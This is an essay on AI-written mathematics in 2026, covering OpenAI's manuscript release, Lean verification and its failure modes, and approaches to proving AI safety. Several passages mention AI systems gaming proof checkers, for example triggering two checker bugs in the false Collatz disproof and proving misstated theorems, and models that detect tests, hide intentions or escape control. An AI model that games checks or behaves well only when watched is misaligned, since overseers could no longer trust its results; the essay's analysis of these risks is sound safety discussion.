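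The error then spread to two more manuscripts that used the same construction. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew all three on 7 October. None of them had been formalised. Lean would have caught the mistake, because it doesn't let a user apply a theorem without proving that its conditions hold.

This was a tiny error cascade. It stopped at the second layer, and both dependent papers came from the same release, so OpenAI could find them and withdraw them together. By contrast, Voevodsky's false lemma went unnoticed for years while other people built on it. The Weil manuscript is dated 18 September, so its error apparently survived for almost three weeks before publication and about a day after. That is modest evidence that publishing helps to expose mistakes, although someone inside OpenAI may have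 found this one.

OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts, and Leech and colleagues consider such revisions normal for mathematics at the frontier. In total, OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%. The true error rate may be higher, because these changes came within days, before people could have read most of the papers closely.

An error that spreads from a more important paper could do much more damage. One manuscript addresses a famous question by arguing that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, counting whole numbers as fractions. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for whole-number solutions. Leech and colleagues point out that the 62-page argument relies on two other new manuscripts from the release, both unconfirmed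 when they wrote. If each of the three had an independent 2% chance of a fatal error, the whole argument would have about a 6% chance of failing.

Another much-used manuscript was safer to build on because it had a Lean proof, which someone outside OpenAI rechecked, and a formal statement only nine lines long. The 199-page manuscript proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Four other papers in the release cite it. The Riemann hypothesis, proved the following month, puts all the nontrivial zeros at real part 1/2, but the October result also covers a wider class of functions.

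### What OpenAI's advisers had asked for

Before publishing, OpenAI consulted AGMAI, an independent advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study. The group asked mathematicians how a laboratory should release such results and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) a week before OpenAI released the manuscripts.

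The group first asked laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. If they do it anyway, it wants significant results published as soon as possible. When a mathematician fully understands a paper, that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. The group wrote separate rules for papers that nobody yet understands, and OpenAI followed them only in part:

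| What the group recommended | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Formalise "as far as possible", and state each paper's status where this would take too long | Formalised about 42% of headline results, and warned that some of the others "could have issues" |
| Publish the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for every result | Published prompts and reasoning summaries for ten results, and an average computing cost for the release |
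| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve, and how people chose them | Reported that the model had tried about 4,000 problems |
| Put the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls | Used its own repository on GitHub, and said it was looking at community-hosted alternatives |
| Cite earlier sources of the ideas, and write in the style of an ordinary paper | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
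| Pay for the work of understanding the results, with mathematicians in charge of it | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

The rule on formalisation is a sensible compromise. It doesn't hold back a good proof just because formalising it would take years, and readers know in the meantime how far they can trust the proof. The label can also be precise. A paper might be formalised except for some standard results that mathematicians already accept, and knowing this is much more useful than knowing only that the paper is "unverified". Jaffe and Quinn wanted labels for the same reason, but their proposal relied on authors to recognise their own gaps, while Lean's record of what it has checked doesn't depend on the author's judgement.

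The group didn't say how long a delay is too long, and the answer is changing quickly as formalisation gets faster. Hales's team took eleven years to formalise a proof of the Kepler conjecture, while Axiom's agents formalised the classification of finite simple groups in 24 days. If a laboratory can formalise an important proof in a few weeks, it loses little by waiting. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, however, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible, because they expect that doing it badly would cause lasting damage.

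The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, had raised the underlying worry on 2 June. It describes a mathematics in which named authors take responsibility for their results and anyone can in principle check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. It warns that AI can produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from real proofs, and that formalised statements may not match the mathematics people had in mind. OpenAI published its arguments for anyone to check, but they had no author who understood them and could answer for them. The company's promise to correct mistakes only partly makes up for this.

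### The case for releasing early

Keeping a solution secret harms everyone else working on the problem. A doctoral student could spend years on a question that a company has already settled. Announcing the solution without the proof, as OpenAI did with many results in September, may be even worse, because it discourages people from working on the problem while giving them nothing to use. Once OpenAI had told mathematicians that the problems were solved, releasing the manuscripts quickly was much better than making mathematicians wait for them.

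Other people can also use a result in ways its finder never thought of. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, published by OpenAI, lists research that followed OpenAI's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture. One follow-up paper disproves another conjecture, that a finite set of real numbers must produce either very many different sums or very many different products. Another concerns how fast a computer can find the two points in a collection that are furthest apart. This is good evidence that AI results can lead to further research, but OpenAI chose the example, and it doesn't show how often an average manuscript does so.

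Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that the mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". On this view, a preprint is published so that others can check it. Hundreds of specialists can look for errors at the same time, each starting with the problem they know best. Even a failed proof may contain a useful method, as Poincaré's errors did.

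All this depends on people being able to read the papers. A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer complained that most were hard to read even for experts. Someone had asked Claude to rewrite one and got a clearer version, so the commentator asked why OpenAI hadn't done the same. The advisory group had already told laboratories to improve the writing before release. This would probably have delayed the papers by days or weeks, and readers would have gained far more than they lost by waiting.

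### Ninety-nine good papers and one bad one

The number theorist Alex Kontorovich made the best-known argument against relying on unverified AI papers a year before the release. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) imagines a system that writes 100 research papers a day, of which 99 are completely correct and one contains an error. Kontorovich would not rely on it, because he would have to check all 100 papers to find the error and might still miss it. Checking a research paper may be nearly as hard as writing one. He would much prefer a system that wrote only ten papers a year, each with a formal proof and a formal statement he could read himself.

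Kontorovich accepts that human papers contain errors too, probably in more than one paper in a hundred, but he argues that readers have learned to judge them by how clearly the author explains things, whether the methods are used in a standard way and whether the difficult cases get proper attention. When one system writes every paper in the same confident style, these signs no longer separate good papers from bad ones. First Proof supports his argument, since its wrong proofs were written confidently and their mistakes were in places where readers pay the least attention.

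Kontorovich goes too far in saying that any error rate above zero makes the tool unusable. At a 1% error rate, a mathematician who relies on one paper has a 99% chance that it is sound, which is good enough for deciding what to work on next. If a theorem needs 50 of the papers, the chance that all are sound falls to about 61%, assuming the errors are independent. Kontorovich grants that the papers would be worth mining for ideas, so his argument is about building on their results, and there it is very strong.

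The October release was also less uniform than his imaginary one, because readers could separate the results with formal proofs from the 419 without them. If 99% of those 419 were correct, about four would be wrong, and readers couldn't tell which from the text. Some would still be easier to check than others. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372 results, and a single explicit example is often quicker to test than a general proof. When Kontorovich was writing, mathematicians couldn't even state most of the theorems he cared about using formal libraries, so he had to choose between many unverified papers and a few verified ones. A year later, OpenAI released hundreds of formal proofs in a day.

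### Checked but unread

DeMillo and Lipton wouldn't be satisfied even if all 722 manuscripts had formal proofs. Their objection goes back to *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, a 1979 paper they wrote with Alan Perlis. Many computer scientists then hoped to prove programs correct the way mathematicians prove theorems, and the paper argued that they had misunderstood why people believe theorems. People come to believe a theorem by reading, criticizing and reusing it, a process DeMillo and Lipton still insist on, but nobody would read or pass on a long, dull formal proof that a program works.

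In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton apply the same test to AI-written mathematics. Producing a manuscript now takes a few hours of computing, but understanding one still takes a mathematician's time. If an expert needed a week for each of the 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take about 15 working years. Nobody learns anything from a correct theorem that goes unread, and searching through hundreds of theorems uses up the attention that mathematicians need for the important ones.

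Part of the 1979 argument is weaker now. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture settled a question that referees couldn't, even though hardly anyone will read it. People can also use a true theorem without understanding its proof. For example, a number theorist who needs the 7/8 result can rely on the formal statement alone.

"Noise" is also too harsh a word for the most important results. Within days, mathematicians had written digests, compiled a catalogue and rechecked the Lean proof of the zeta result. This is the social process that DeMillo and Lipton describe, and it started because the problems were famous. Leech and colleagues found only 90 of the 372 problems on an AI-ranked list of the 500 most important open problems. The objection is much more convincing for the other 282, since many of those results may never be read carefully.

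The advisory group agrees with DeMillo and Lipton that people must still come to understand the results, but it doesn't want laboratories to withhold them until then. It asks the laboratories to pay for the work of understanding them, while mathematicians decide what to study. With so much to read, it would make sense to start with the unformalised papers that other results depend on. For example, the two manuscripts behind the theorem about solutions in fractions should come well before one that nobody has cited.

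## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

The October manuscripts that came with Lean code are safer to build on than the others, but "checked in Lean" can mean several things. In his November 2026 post on Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives four questions to ask before trusting a theorem because of AI-written Lean code. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes what happened when that website, which AI models write, asked them about its own 26 Lean files:

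| Buzzard's question | Result for the 26 files |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the theorem in words? | The site corrected 13 descriptions that claimed more than the files proved |
| Does the code compile? | Two files failed under the newest version of Lean |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Yes, but under the newest version eight theorems relied on an axiom that the site said they avoided |
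| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's kernel? | No sign of it: six kernels accepted every file |

The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks whether a finished proof is valid. The first question caused the most trouble, and Lean can't be used to answer it. AI agents did the reading needed to answer it, so they may have missed some mismatches.

### Stating the right theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives an attempt to state it in Lean that is equivalent to this one:

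```
def FermatClaim : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In words, if n is a natural number and is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Anyone trying to prove this version would discover the mistake, because no proof would compile. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, point out that an AI system that made the same mistake about zero and was also free to look for a disproof could produce a valid formal proof that Fermat's Last Theorem is false.

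A Lean expert can spot the missing condition in two lines of code, but many statements are far longer. At the time of Buzzard's post, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions, because Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, didn't yet have them.

Sometimes the Lean code correctly states a lesser result instead of the paper's main theorem, as it does for roughly 38 of OpenAI's 290 theorems. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard considers even the corollary impressive, and OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more. But a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily think the proof of the conjecture had been machine-checked.

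### Compiling the code and checking its assumptions

Compiling Lean code means running it through Lean, which checks the proofs. This is easy for a short file but not for the largest AI-written proofs. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

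Code can also compile without proving anything. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* describes Lean's placeholder `sorry` as a way to mark a proof you plan to fill in later. Lean accepts it with a warning. A file can also add an axiom that assumes the difficult part.

Comparator, a tool listed in Lean's package index, guards against both. The user supplies a list of permitted axioms and a trusted file that states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator tests whether the submitted code proves exactly that statement from those axioms alone. Buzzard ran it on Anthropic's proof, which passed. But someone has to write the trusted file, and Rute (2025) warned Lean users that it could contain a mistake too.

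### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Anthropic's proof took 11 days and is more than 13.4 million lines long, about five times the size of Mathlib. It follows a 1995 account of Andrew Wiles's argument and covers prime exponents from 17 upwards. Mathematicians had already formalised the cases for smaller odd primes. Buzzard has a grant of £1 million over five years to formalise a more modern proof, and he had promised only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. Earlier in 2026, Klowden and Tao estimated that formalising a proof usually took five to ten times as long as writing it.

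In Xena Project's *FLT* (2026), Buzzard congratulates Anthropic but writes that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about Fermat's Last Theorem from the work. He was already 99.9% sure the proof was right, and most number theorists were certain. He is continuing his own project, which will add basic objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and produce a document for exploring the modern proof.

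Avigad and colleagues, including Buzzard, think the Fermat code probably has little lasting value. They argue that when nobody seriously doubts a theorem, a formal proof is worth having only for what people can do with it afterwards. They want to try out generalisations, find connections between fields and improve definitions, and a huge body of code written to finish one proof doesn't help much with that.

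They describe a similar case in sphere packing. A team was formalising Maryna Viazovska's work on the densest way to pack spheres in higher dimensions when the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written formal proof in February 2026. Avigad and colleagues accuse the company of trying to hijack the project. The team found that cleaning up the company's code for the eight-dimensional case was more work than starting again, so they discarded it and continued with their own version, still with a lot of help from AI.

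Avigad and colleagues conclude that a bad formalisation is worse than none. The sphere-packing case only partly supports this, because the team could discard the code. Avigad and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that if a company gets the credit for formalising a theorem first, fewer people may want to do the slower work of making the result usable.

The Fermat project is also a poor guide to what formalisation can achieve, because experts had already studied that proof closely. Buzzard is more excited about checking papers that rely on results "known to the experts" but never fully written down. For instance, when Axiom formalised the classification of finite simple groups, it found a false step that specialists had missed for 40 years.

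### Navier–Stokes: convincing but hard to follow

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water flow. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", which means that some quantity becomes infinite in a finite time. In a much simpler example of blow-up, a quantity y that starts at 1 and grows at the rate y² equals 1/(1 − t) at time t, so it becomes infinite at t = 1.

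On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a 166-page proof that solutions can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a case the official prize problem allows. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, exchanging about 2.7 million messages. Writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours, about a fifth as long.

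Avigad and colleagues call the written Navier–Stokes proof "mostly incomprehensible", but they report that there seems to be little doubt about the result. Unlike in the case of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Lean proof settled an open question. Klowden and Tao had warned that AI systems trained only for formal correctness might produce "odorless" proofs, which pass every check but give readers little sense of why the theorem is true. The Navier–Stokes proof seems to be one.

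Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, object that the Lean proof doesn't follow the written one. In their first, easy example, they gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true claim, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. They asked for the same argument in Lean, and the model returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted it, although the argument they had asked the model to translate was wrong.

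Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler mismatch in Lemma 8.6 of the Navier–Stokes paper. The lemma concerns a smooth function F on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, and the function you get by undoing a certain kind of differentiation. To control the first m derivatives of the new function, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of F. The corresponding Lean results use m + 5, so they are weaker.

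A rough calculation shows why both versions can work. Split F into waves, and let k measure a wave's frequency.

1. If you can control r derivatives of F, the wave at frequency k has size at most about 1/kʳ.
2. Undoing the differentiation can multiply this by about k.
3. Taking m derivatives can multiply it by about kᵐ.

The result is roughly k to the power m + 1 − r. On a two-dimensional surface, the sum over all waves is finite if this power is below −2. The power is −3 when r = m + 4 and −4 when r = m + 5. F is smooth, so the extra derivative is always available.

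The other mismatch is in a step towards proving that two solutions with the same starting conditions are identical. The written bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The Lean proof reaches its bound by a different argument.

Neither mismatch makes the theorem false, because a theorem needs only one valid proof, and Lean checked one. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They argue that nobody should trust the written proof just because the Lean proof compiled. A mathematician who needs Lemma 8.6 for other work should therefore use the version that Lean checked, or check the written one independently. The same limitation applies to the Kepler proof, which Hales's team rewrote before formalising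 it.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in every case. This rules out a translator that never fails, but it doesn't show that translators will often fail on ordinary papers. When asked to look for mismatches, GPT-6 Astra found each of the two in the Navier–Stokes case in just over three minutes, though confirming them by hand took much longer.

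The mathematician Benjamin Friedman has a broader objection to relying on Lean. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he says he believes claims verified in Lean, but calls this belief basically an appeal to authority. He thinks mathematicians come to know a theorem by trying to doubt it, which also sharpens their intuition. This is a good reason to study the Navier–Stokes proof, but a weaker reason not to use the result, because mathematicians already rely on many published theorems whose proofs they haven't read. With a Lean proof, they can at least rerun the check themselves.

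### A false theorem that Lean accepted

Lean itself can also be wrong. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Starting from 6, for example, gives 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Lean accepted the disproof, which contained no `sorry`, even though the disproof was invalid.

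De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that, in certain complicated definitions, the kernel discarded a component that nothing else used without checking it. In the false proof, that component contained an invalid expression. Another part of Lean normally catches such expressions first, but this proof's definition went straight to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan used this method to write a short proof of a contradiction. A contradiction implies every statement, so someone could have used the same bug to "prove" any theorem. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report.

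A second checker, nanoda, had also accepted the disproof. Chris Bailey had written nanoda independently in another programming language, so it didn't share Lean's bug. But the week-old version that checked the disproof had a different bug, which let through exactly the expression that Lean never inspected. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of nanoda's bug. An honest attempt at a proof would hardly ever trigger two unrelated bugs at once, but a system that searches for anything the checkers will accept is much more likely to find a way to do so.

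Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared the extra checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only for it to break down too. But two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI cybersecurity system had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. A second checker is therefore worth having, but it has to be up to date.

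De Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that by October Lean came with four extra kernels. One has a formal proof of consistency, which Claude wrote under close human supervision. That proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it, so the proof isn't completely independent. De Moura also says that the current way of running outside kernels doesn't work for the very largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines. People are also least able to read the proofs in these projects.

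Kernel bugs are less common than wrong or incomplete statements. Kumar's false proof got attention quickly because it contradicted a famous conjecture. A formal statement that is slightly too weak can go unnoticed for much longer.

### Left to Solve

In late November 2026 Guillaume Baud, an 18-year-old engineering student in France, launched Left to Solve, a website where anyone can set an AI agent to work on open mathematical problems. According to its home page, "a proof checker, not a person" decides whether a solution counts. After two days, 新智元's *全球AI数学大会战！48小时攻破2400道难题，幕后竟是18岁少年* (2026) reported more than 2,400 solved problems and said that a proof that compiles is 100% correct. On 1 December Tom's Guide gave a higher count in *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*.

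These headlines reported accepted proofs as solved problems. At one point the site's home page listed 368 Lean proofs, mostly of known results, and no solved open problems. In Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a post on his blog, DeMillo writes that thousands of accepted proofs still need someone to judge them and that many, though he gives no exact number, already count as answers to the wrong question.

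An agent can easily prove the wrong statement without cheating. The Erdős–Straus conjecture, for example, says that for every whole number n from 2 upwards, 4/n is the sum of three fractions 1/x, 1/y and 1/z, where x, y and z are positive whole numbers. For n = 5, 4/5 = 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/20. If someone states the conjecture in Lean using only natural numbers, division rounds down, so 4/n becomes 0 whenever n is above 4, and 1/2 also becomes 0. Setting x, y and z all to 2 then gives 0 = 0 + 0 + 0, and the cases n = 2, 3 and 4 are just as easy. An agent could "solve" the conjecture in a few lines, and Lean would correctly accept the proof because it is valid for the statement as written.

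This kind of mistake is more dangerous than Buzzard's misstated Fermat theorem, because here the proof succeeds. When thousands of agents look for anything they can prove, they will find the badly stated problems first. An unexpectedly short proof of an old conjecture is therefore a good reason to reread the statement.

Some of the short proofs are probably genuine. 新智元 gives the example of a Claude agent that used 37 lines of Lean to prove a 2011 conjecture giving a formula for a number sequence. A claim about a specific sequence is relatively easy to state correctly and to test on its first few terms.

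### Does cheap checking make speculation safer?

Klowden and Tao think mathematicians have been reluctant to move far from rigorous proof partly because they have seen so much bad work from people who did. They argue that if computers can reliably produce and check proofs, mathematicians may be able to explore heuristics, experimental evidence and speculative theories more safely. Avigad and colleagues imagine AI systems that write formal proofs as they work, check them constantly in Lean and automatically drop incorrect reasoning.

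The argument depends on how long it takes to find out that a guess is wrong. Suppose a guess has a 1 in 20 chance of being right. If testing each guess takes a month, a mathematician will need about 20 months on average to find one that works, and will probably stick to safer ideas. If each test takes a day, the search will take about 20 days. Lean also stops wrong guesses from spreading, because it doesn't accept a claim as a theorem without a proof.

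*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri et al., 2026) describes an AI agent that attempted 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. The success rate on the Erdős problems was below 3%, which would be impractical if experts had to read every failed attempt, but Lean rejected the failures automatically.

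In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes how machine-checked proof changes ordinary research. His papers on equations like Navier–Stokes often exceed 100 pages, with five or six largely separate parts that must fit together at the end. He and his collaborators now have AI formalise individual parts as "checkpoints", which he says lets them "take bigger risks and be more creative". This is one enthusiastic researcher's experience, but it is the most direct evidence that strict checking can encourage speculation.

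Someone still has to write correct formal statements, and the effort this takes hasn't fallen as fast as the effort of proving them. Left to Solve at one point listed 57,410 open problems, but only 1,939, about 3%, had a formal statement that an agent could try to prove.

Taylor's case is easier because he knows what his own theorems should say. About ten hours of Lean classes were enough for him to check the formal statements of his papers confidently. When an AI system has chosen the definitions, written the paper and stated the theorem, nobody starts with that knowledge, so an expert has to work out what each definition means, as with the 218 special terms in the AI release described earlier.

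This careful reading can wait until the final statement is ready to announce. While someone is exploring, AI can write rough statements of the intermediate steps. If one is wrong, either its proof will fail or it won't fit with the next step. Lean lets later steps use only what earlier ones actually proved, so a badly stated lemma can waste time but can't make the final theorem false.

Good libraries also reduce the work of checking definitions, because once experts have checked a definition in Mathlib, everyone can use it. This is why a deep result about the Riemann zeta function can be stated in nine lines, while stating the Hodge conjecture still takes thousands. Avigad and colleagues also have a strong reason to prefer slow, careful library-building to mass formalisation, since a wrong definition in a shared library would affect every theorem that uses it.

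The argument is weakest for speculation that nobody can yet state precisely. Lean couldn't have tested Enriques's displacements before Grothendieck defined them, or Heaviside's √p before someone decided what it meant. Easy checking would also have been little help with the 1991 prediction about curves on the quintic until 1994, when mathematicians had a definition of the numbers it predicted.

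## AI safety research, where most claims cannot be formally proved

Lean can check a claim only after someone has stated it precisely, and nobody has managed this for most of the claims that matter in AI safety. For example, "this model will not deceive its users" needs a definition of deception that includes misleading someone with true statements but excludes saying something false by mistake. Such a definition would probably have to refer to what the model believes, and researchers have no reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a similar difficulty with "harm", which has borderline cases that people disagree about.

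Mistakes can also do more harm here. Voevodsky believed his false theorem for 22 years, but it did little damage because hardly anyone used it. If a company releases a model based on a faulty safety argument, the public may be the first to find the fault. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier meant to guard against chemical and biological misuse. Nobody at the company had noticed it earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary for security specialists. A company can close a gap like that once it notices, but if a much more capable model escaped human control, there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

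### Proving safety inside a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI to demonstrate safety at least as strictly as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification within the world model, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it fails.

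A computer-controlled incubator shows how the parts fit together. Suppose the world model is that, with the controller running, a temperature of T degrees becomes 0.9T + 2 a minute later. The specification is that an incubator starting at 20 degrees must never go above 25. The proof is that if T is at most 25, the next temperature is at most 0.9 × 25 + 2 = 24.5. The incubator therefore stays below 25 degrees however long it runs, which testing alone couldn't establish because every test has to end.

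Dalrymple and colleagues think tests are especially weak evidence about AI. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users bypassed its safeguards within a day. A system could also detect that it is being tested and behave well only then.

Some proposed safety guarantees look achievable soon, such as proof that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, so the proof would need an extremely detailed world model.

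The British research agency ARIA, where Dalrymple worked, funds a programme called Safeguarded AI that develops these ideas. *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) sets out its current plan. Researchers would model systems that mix software, physical processes and chance, including some controlled by neural networks. A specification might limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. AI agents would then search for certificates, short mathematical objects that, like the bound of 25 degrees, are hard to find but easy to check. A small trusted program would check the certificates, so nobody would have to trust the agents.

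ARIA's original 2024 plan was more ambitious and hoped to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its safety. Ammann says the plan changed partly because AI improved faster than ARIA expected, which led the agency to move £18 million from training specialised models to building verification tools. The other reason he gives is that international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where it has a good precedent in seL4, the formally verified core of an operating system. seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

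This changes what the proofs are about. Verified software would be harder for anyone to break into, including a hostile AI system, but proving that software is secure doesn't show whether the AI that wrote it is honest.

### What the proof leaves unproved

The proof depends on a world model that nobody has proved. If a warm room adds 3 degrees a minute instead of the 2 in the model, the incubator's temperature climbs towards 30 even though the proof is still valid. The specification may also be wrong, since 25 degrees might already be too hot for the incubator's contents. Ammann accepts that as proofs grow, people have to place their trust in the specifications and assumptions. She wants better tools for auditing them, and monitors that compare the running system with its model. In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) divides the work in the same way, with software checking the answer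 and people checking the question.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, the same formula as for a long chain of argument. But someone has to estimate ε, and an estimate from ordinary use may be much too low, because a system that searches hard for ways to satisfy a specification will tend to find the places where the model is wrong. Agents searching for proofs find badly stated problems in much the same way.

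They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would mean accurate models of the world are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks because the AI has to predict how one plan will turn out, whereas the verifier has to account for everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't audit.

The best reply from proponents of guaranteed safety is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least makes them explicit. If the model assumes that an incubator warms up at a certain rate, for example, anyone can check that with a thermometer. This is a strong reason to build such models wherever possible, but calling the result "guaranteed" is misleading unless the assumptions are stated with it.

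### Arguments that revise an estimate

A third option is to ask for something weaker than proof but more disciplined than opinion. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from mathematicians' habit of treating two things as independent until someone gives a reason to think they are linked, and then correcting the estimate.

Twin primes are a good example. These are primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Near a large number N, about one number in every ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If N and N + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln N)². But they are linked in several ways:

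- **Divisibility by 2.** Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time. N and N + 2 are both odd half the time, because if one is odd, so is the other. This multiplies the estimate by 2.
- **Divisibility by 3.** Two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. N and N + 2 do so only if N leaves remainder 2, which happens a third of the time. The factor is (1/3)/(4/9) = 3/4.
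- **Divisibility by 5.** The probability for unrelated numbers is 16/25. For N and N + 2 it is 3/5, because N can't leave remainder 0 or 3. The factor is 15/16.

Adding up these probabilities for every N below 100 million gives an estimate of the number of twin-prime pairs. The true number is 440,312.

| Links included | Estimated pairs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 333,530 | −24% |
| 2 | 667,060 | +51% |
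| 2 and 3 | 500,295 | +14% |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 469,027 | +7% |
| Every prime | 440,368 | +0.01% |

The final estimate is very accurate, but it doesn't prove that any pairs exist beyond 100 million. In the second row, a valid correction made the estimate worse. Someone who wanted a high number could stop there, and every step of their argument would be correct.

Christiano and colleagues want a general procedure for estimating a mathematical quantity from a set of arguments about it. They call this procedure a heuristic estimator and propose conditions that any good one should meet. Their main open problem is to find an estimator that accepts the intuitively valid uses of the presumption of independence without accepting spurious arguments. Neyman continued this work in his doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). He lists many heuristic arguments in mathematics, including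 Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam's 1971 argument for Fermat's Last Theorem, but found few attempts to formalise the rules behind them.

Such an estimator might predict AI model failures that are too rare for tests to find. Suppose a model does something dangerous only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds on 1 prompt in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, the dangerous behavior occurs on 1 prompt in 100 million. If a researcher then finds that the second condition holds one time in ten when the first does, the estimate rises to 1 in 100,000. A test of 10,000 prompts would still miss the problem 90% of the time, but a billion prompts in actual use would produce about 10,000 failures.

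This method's estimates can be badly wrong if a link goes unnoticed, as Fermat's equation aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ shows. With positive whole numbers up to X, there are roughly X³ choices of a, b and c, and aⁿ + bⁿ − cⁿ is typically about as large as Xⁿ, so it should equal zero about X³/Xⁿ times. For n = 4, each doubling of X should bring half as many new solutions as the last, so we would correctly expect few or none. For n = 3, each doubling should bring the same number, so we would expect infinitely many. But there are none, because the equation has a structure that this count ignores. A model that hid its intentions would have a similar structure, since one hidden aim could link failures that look unrelated.

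### Letting AI do the safety research

AI companies increasingly expect AI to do much of the work of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. In Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says the companies fear that humanity will otherwise get "left in the dust".

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks there is a real chance that we can. He suggests aiming first for AI systems that do alignment research as well as the best human researchers, which may be easier to build than a fully aligned superintelligence. Carlsmith has since joined Anthropic.

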